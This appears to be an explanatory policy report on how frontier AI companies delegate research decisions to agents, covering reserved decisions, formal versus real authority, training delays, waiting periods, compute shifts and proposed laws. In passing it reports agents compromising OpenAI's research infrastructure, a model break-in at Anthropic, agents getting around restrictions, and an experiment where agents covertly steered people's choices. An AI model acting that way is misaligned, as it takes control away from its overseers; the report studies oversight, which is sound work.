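At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Pistillo and colleagues, citing the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy and a 2024 OpenAI post on its safety practices, found that such decisions at frontier companies belong to chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and officers such as the one who oversees Anthropic's policy. Smaller decisions are already moving to agents. At Google DeepMind, for instance, agents control part of the computing budget for experiments, although the company says people remain involved in the research.

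A policy that gives a decision to the chief executive doesn't rule out delegating it to an agent later. Pistillo and colleagues say it is unclear which decisions the companies commit to leaving to people, however capable their agents become.

On 2 November, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. It has not said which decisions, and saying it is considering a requirement does not commit it to one. But investors can sue over misleading statements in such filings, so this is probably a fair account of how far its plans had got. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold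 that one METR researcher thought it had already crossed.

### A public list of reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list its reserved decisions, meaning those it commits to leaving to people however capable its agents become. Companies would give the list to the government, publish it in their safety documents, or both. The report suggests several candidates:

- starting a costly pretraining run or scaling up an experiment
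- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- delaying or pausing development because of a risk assessment
- shutting down agents or retiring a model

Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes some of these decisions, such as whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project. It leaves out safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

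If the list were public, outsiders would notice when a company dropped an item. Companies would also have to describe any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people, whether by accident or by getting around a restriction. Automated reviewers like the one in Codex can refuse only actions that someone has defined as risky, and OpenAI cautions that its reviewer does not guarantee security.

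A list protects only the decisions that people recognise as important. If the company with the faulty data filter reserved the approval of every pretraining run, its executives would see a plan with hundreds of changes, one of them the filter, and a summary saying that each change had raised a score. Reserving all those smaller decisions too would bring back the bottleneck that the company delegated the work to avoid. Pistillo and colleagues also propose tracking how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion. Capping this would limit what agents can do between approvals, though the filter needed only two small training runs to look like a success.

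### Signing a decision and making it

A person can sign off on every decision reserved for people and still leave the real choice to an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied this problem between managers and their subordinates. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever knows more about the options.

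In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The manager succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A manager who succeeds picks the project they prefer. One who fails approves whatever the subordinate recommends, as long as their interests are similar enough. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability:

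(1 − E) × e

Suppose agents always have a recommendation, so e is 1, and a research lead has time to study 80% of their proposals properly. The agents then effectively decide the other 20%. If they bring five times as many proposals and the lead's hours stay the same, the lead can study only 16% and the agents effectively decide 84%, even though the lead still signs every proposal. Overload and urgency are both common at AI companies, and Aghion and Tirole list them among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority.

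Approving a recommendation without studying it can be sensible. In the model, it works well when the subordinate usually prefers the same project as the manager, and a lead who rejected everything they hadn't studied would waste a lot of good work. But a lead needs some way to know that an agent's preferences match their own, which companies find hard to establish. An agent could also steer the lead's decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that researchers had secretly assigned their agent to favour.

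Pistillo and colleagues would test whether approvals involve any judgement by planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for reserved decisions, and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. This is harder than planting bugs in code. A company may start only a few large training runs a year, which is too few for a reliable estimate, and a convincing bad plan for one would take a lot of work to write. The count also has to be compared with how often people reject sound proposals. Someone who rejects 15 of 20 flawed proposals seems careful, unless they also reject 15 of every 20 sound ones.

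### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

A company can give overloaded reviewers more time for each proposal by slowing down. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Dario Amodei explains that pretraining will start in January instead of November, mainly so that Anthropic can better protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and improve its alignment. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

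Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on capabilities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this an experiment. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow.

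*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much these measures would slow AI down. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | AI Futures Project's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
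|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

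The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic continues its research during it, so the training run that starts in January can include improvements its staff and agents make in November and December. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Even then, Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

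The two sets of estimates don't confirm each other, since they rely on the same model. Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain and thinks the 2–3 days is slightly too low, but he also generously assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

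### Is time for checking a separate benefit?

These estimates measure how much later certain capabilities would arrive, but a delay could also give people time to find mistakes. That time is especially useful just before pretraining, while a mistake like the faulty data filter is still easy to fix.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of comprehension audits that gives a rough idea of what people could do in this time. Two auditors would conduct about two audits a week. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors already know the company and pick contributions at random, their chance of finding at least one failure depends on the length of the delay.

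| Time available | Audits | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 | 34% |
| 6 weeks | 12 | 72% |
| 60 days | 17 | 83% |
| 90 days | 25 | 93% |

By this measure, six weeks could be well worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later.

How much a delay helps depends on what the agents do during it. Suppose they finish 50 changes a week and people can check 10. Over a six-week delay, the number of unchecked changes grows by 240. If the company instead decides before the delay which changes will go into the next model, people can check 60 more of them before training starts. A delay therefore helps reviewers most if the company also stops giving them more to review.

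It also needs enough reviewers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could improve checking more than the delay itself, although Amodei's stated reasons for the delay don't include reviewing agents' code or experiments.

The 14-day wait comes after training, when a company can test the new model before letting it write the next data filter. Anthropic says that when people review a transcript, they almost always do so within a week of its creation, so two weeks is enough to act on many of the problems that monitors flag. But the company took about seven months to discover its models' first break-in, and even a 90-day wait would have ended long before then.

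In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must make wise use of the time we gain". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, was not convinced that they were doing so. In early September, he called the companies' temporary slowdowns a good first step, but said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing and that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable instead of ad hoc (Fortune, 2026).

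### Where OpenAI's computing power went

OpenAI's restrictions of July and August 2026 are a rare case of a company publishing what happened during a slowdown. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) on the latest models it intended to release.

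Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Until 6 August, most of the computing power still used for experiments with Astra-class models (the group that includes GPT-6 Astra) went to testing new safety and security measures. The slowdown led to more checking in those weeks.

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, so OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

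These percentages imply that total use of computing power fell by just over 2%, while the Astra-class share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, they lost 59.2 and the other models gained about 50. That gain was 17.2% of what the other models had been using, so they started at about 293 units. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384.

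OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and that staff described doing so. The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, and a single week may not be typical. Even so, the restriction seems to have moved work away from the model that worried OpenAI without reducing the total much. Reviewers would have had about as much to check as before, because experiments on other models also produce code and results.

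Lifland prefers a cap on all the computing power a company uses for AI research over limits on particular models. Such a cap would prevent this kind of switching, but it could also hold back safety experiments. Exempting those experiments would give companies a reason to label more of their work as safety research.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

The Next Web reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

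To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which is how uncertain the model is about the next word in a text. If the model gives the n words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of √(2 × 8) = 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity on the same text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. The employee still considers it much better than computing power alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

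Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity also doesn't measure how well staff understand the work, so they could lose track of their agents' research while the models stayed below the limit. Much would therefore depend on whether an adequate safeguard has to include evidence that people understand the work.

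Getting every company to agree may be harder than choosing a measure. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to reach such an agreement.

### Continue, slow down or stop?

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision, and OpenAI argues that it could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI as well as improve capabilities. OpenAI adds that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable. It says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard, but OpenAI itself would judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

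In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Lifland instead wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown. If the negotiations fail, he wants the US to resume as slowly as it can without falling behind. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. He calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

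They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Gould and Bostock estimate that the proposed wait of 60 days per model would gain about four months in total, which seems short even by Amodei's standard.

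Other proposals concern who must approve the work, however fast it goes. AI scientists at an international meeting in Beijing declared in a consensus statement that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, treat this as an example of a red line, a limit that should trigger a strong response if crossed. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, including eleven current or former employees of frontier companies. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines would help.

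The researchers, including some who supported red lines, saw three main problems with them:

- Definition: a benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but hard to measure.
- Enforcement: one researcher thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance.
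- Timing: a limit that comes too early blocks useful work, and one that comes too late achieves nothing.

One former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a good argument for using red lines when people are tired or under pressure, because a fixed rule allows no exceptions, however persuasive the agent is.

Reserving some decisions for people partly avoids the problem of defining self-improvement, because it is easier to establish whether a person approved a training run than whether a model can improve itself. It is still difficult to show that the person exercised any judgement.

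Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but its results section includes only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. These findings are compatible, since someone may want both reports and limits. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews took place before agents led much of the research at these companies, so some participants may have changed their minds.

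Some of the people building these systems take the possibility of very rapid progress seriously. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote GovAI's September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions with 20 others, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If AI compressed a year of progress into a month, people would have a twelfth of the time to check each advance, and a rule written for today's pace could quickly become inadequate. But Pistillo and colleagues argue that delegating research to agents is risky even without such an explosion, so companies have reason to settle now which decisions to reserve for people.

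### Proposed laws and agreements

Amodei's essay also outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Licensed third parties or government agencies would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as public releases. Covering internal use matters for delegation because agents may do months of research before the model behind them is released. Lifland supports these measures but expects the government to face disputed judgement calls about which models to block.

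Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

Several bills before the US Congress deal with emergencies:

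- The FRONTIER Act would require companies to have safety frameworks and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have a programme in the Department of Energy develop plans for containing dangerous systems.

Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require specific information about how far companies have delegated their research to AI. Without that information, an official who ordered a company to stop its agents might not know which training runs the agents controlled or whether anyone at the company could take over.

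On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. If the compact requires only a human signature on important decisions, companies could comply while AI agents made the decisions in practice. Requiring evidence of how often people reject agents' flawed proposals would be a stricter test.
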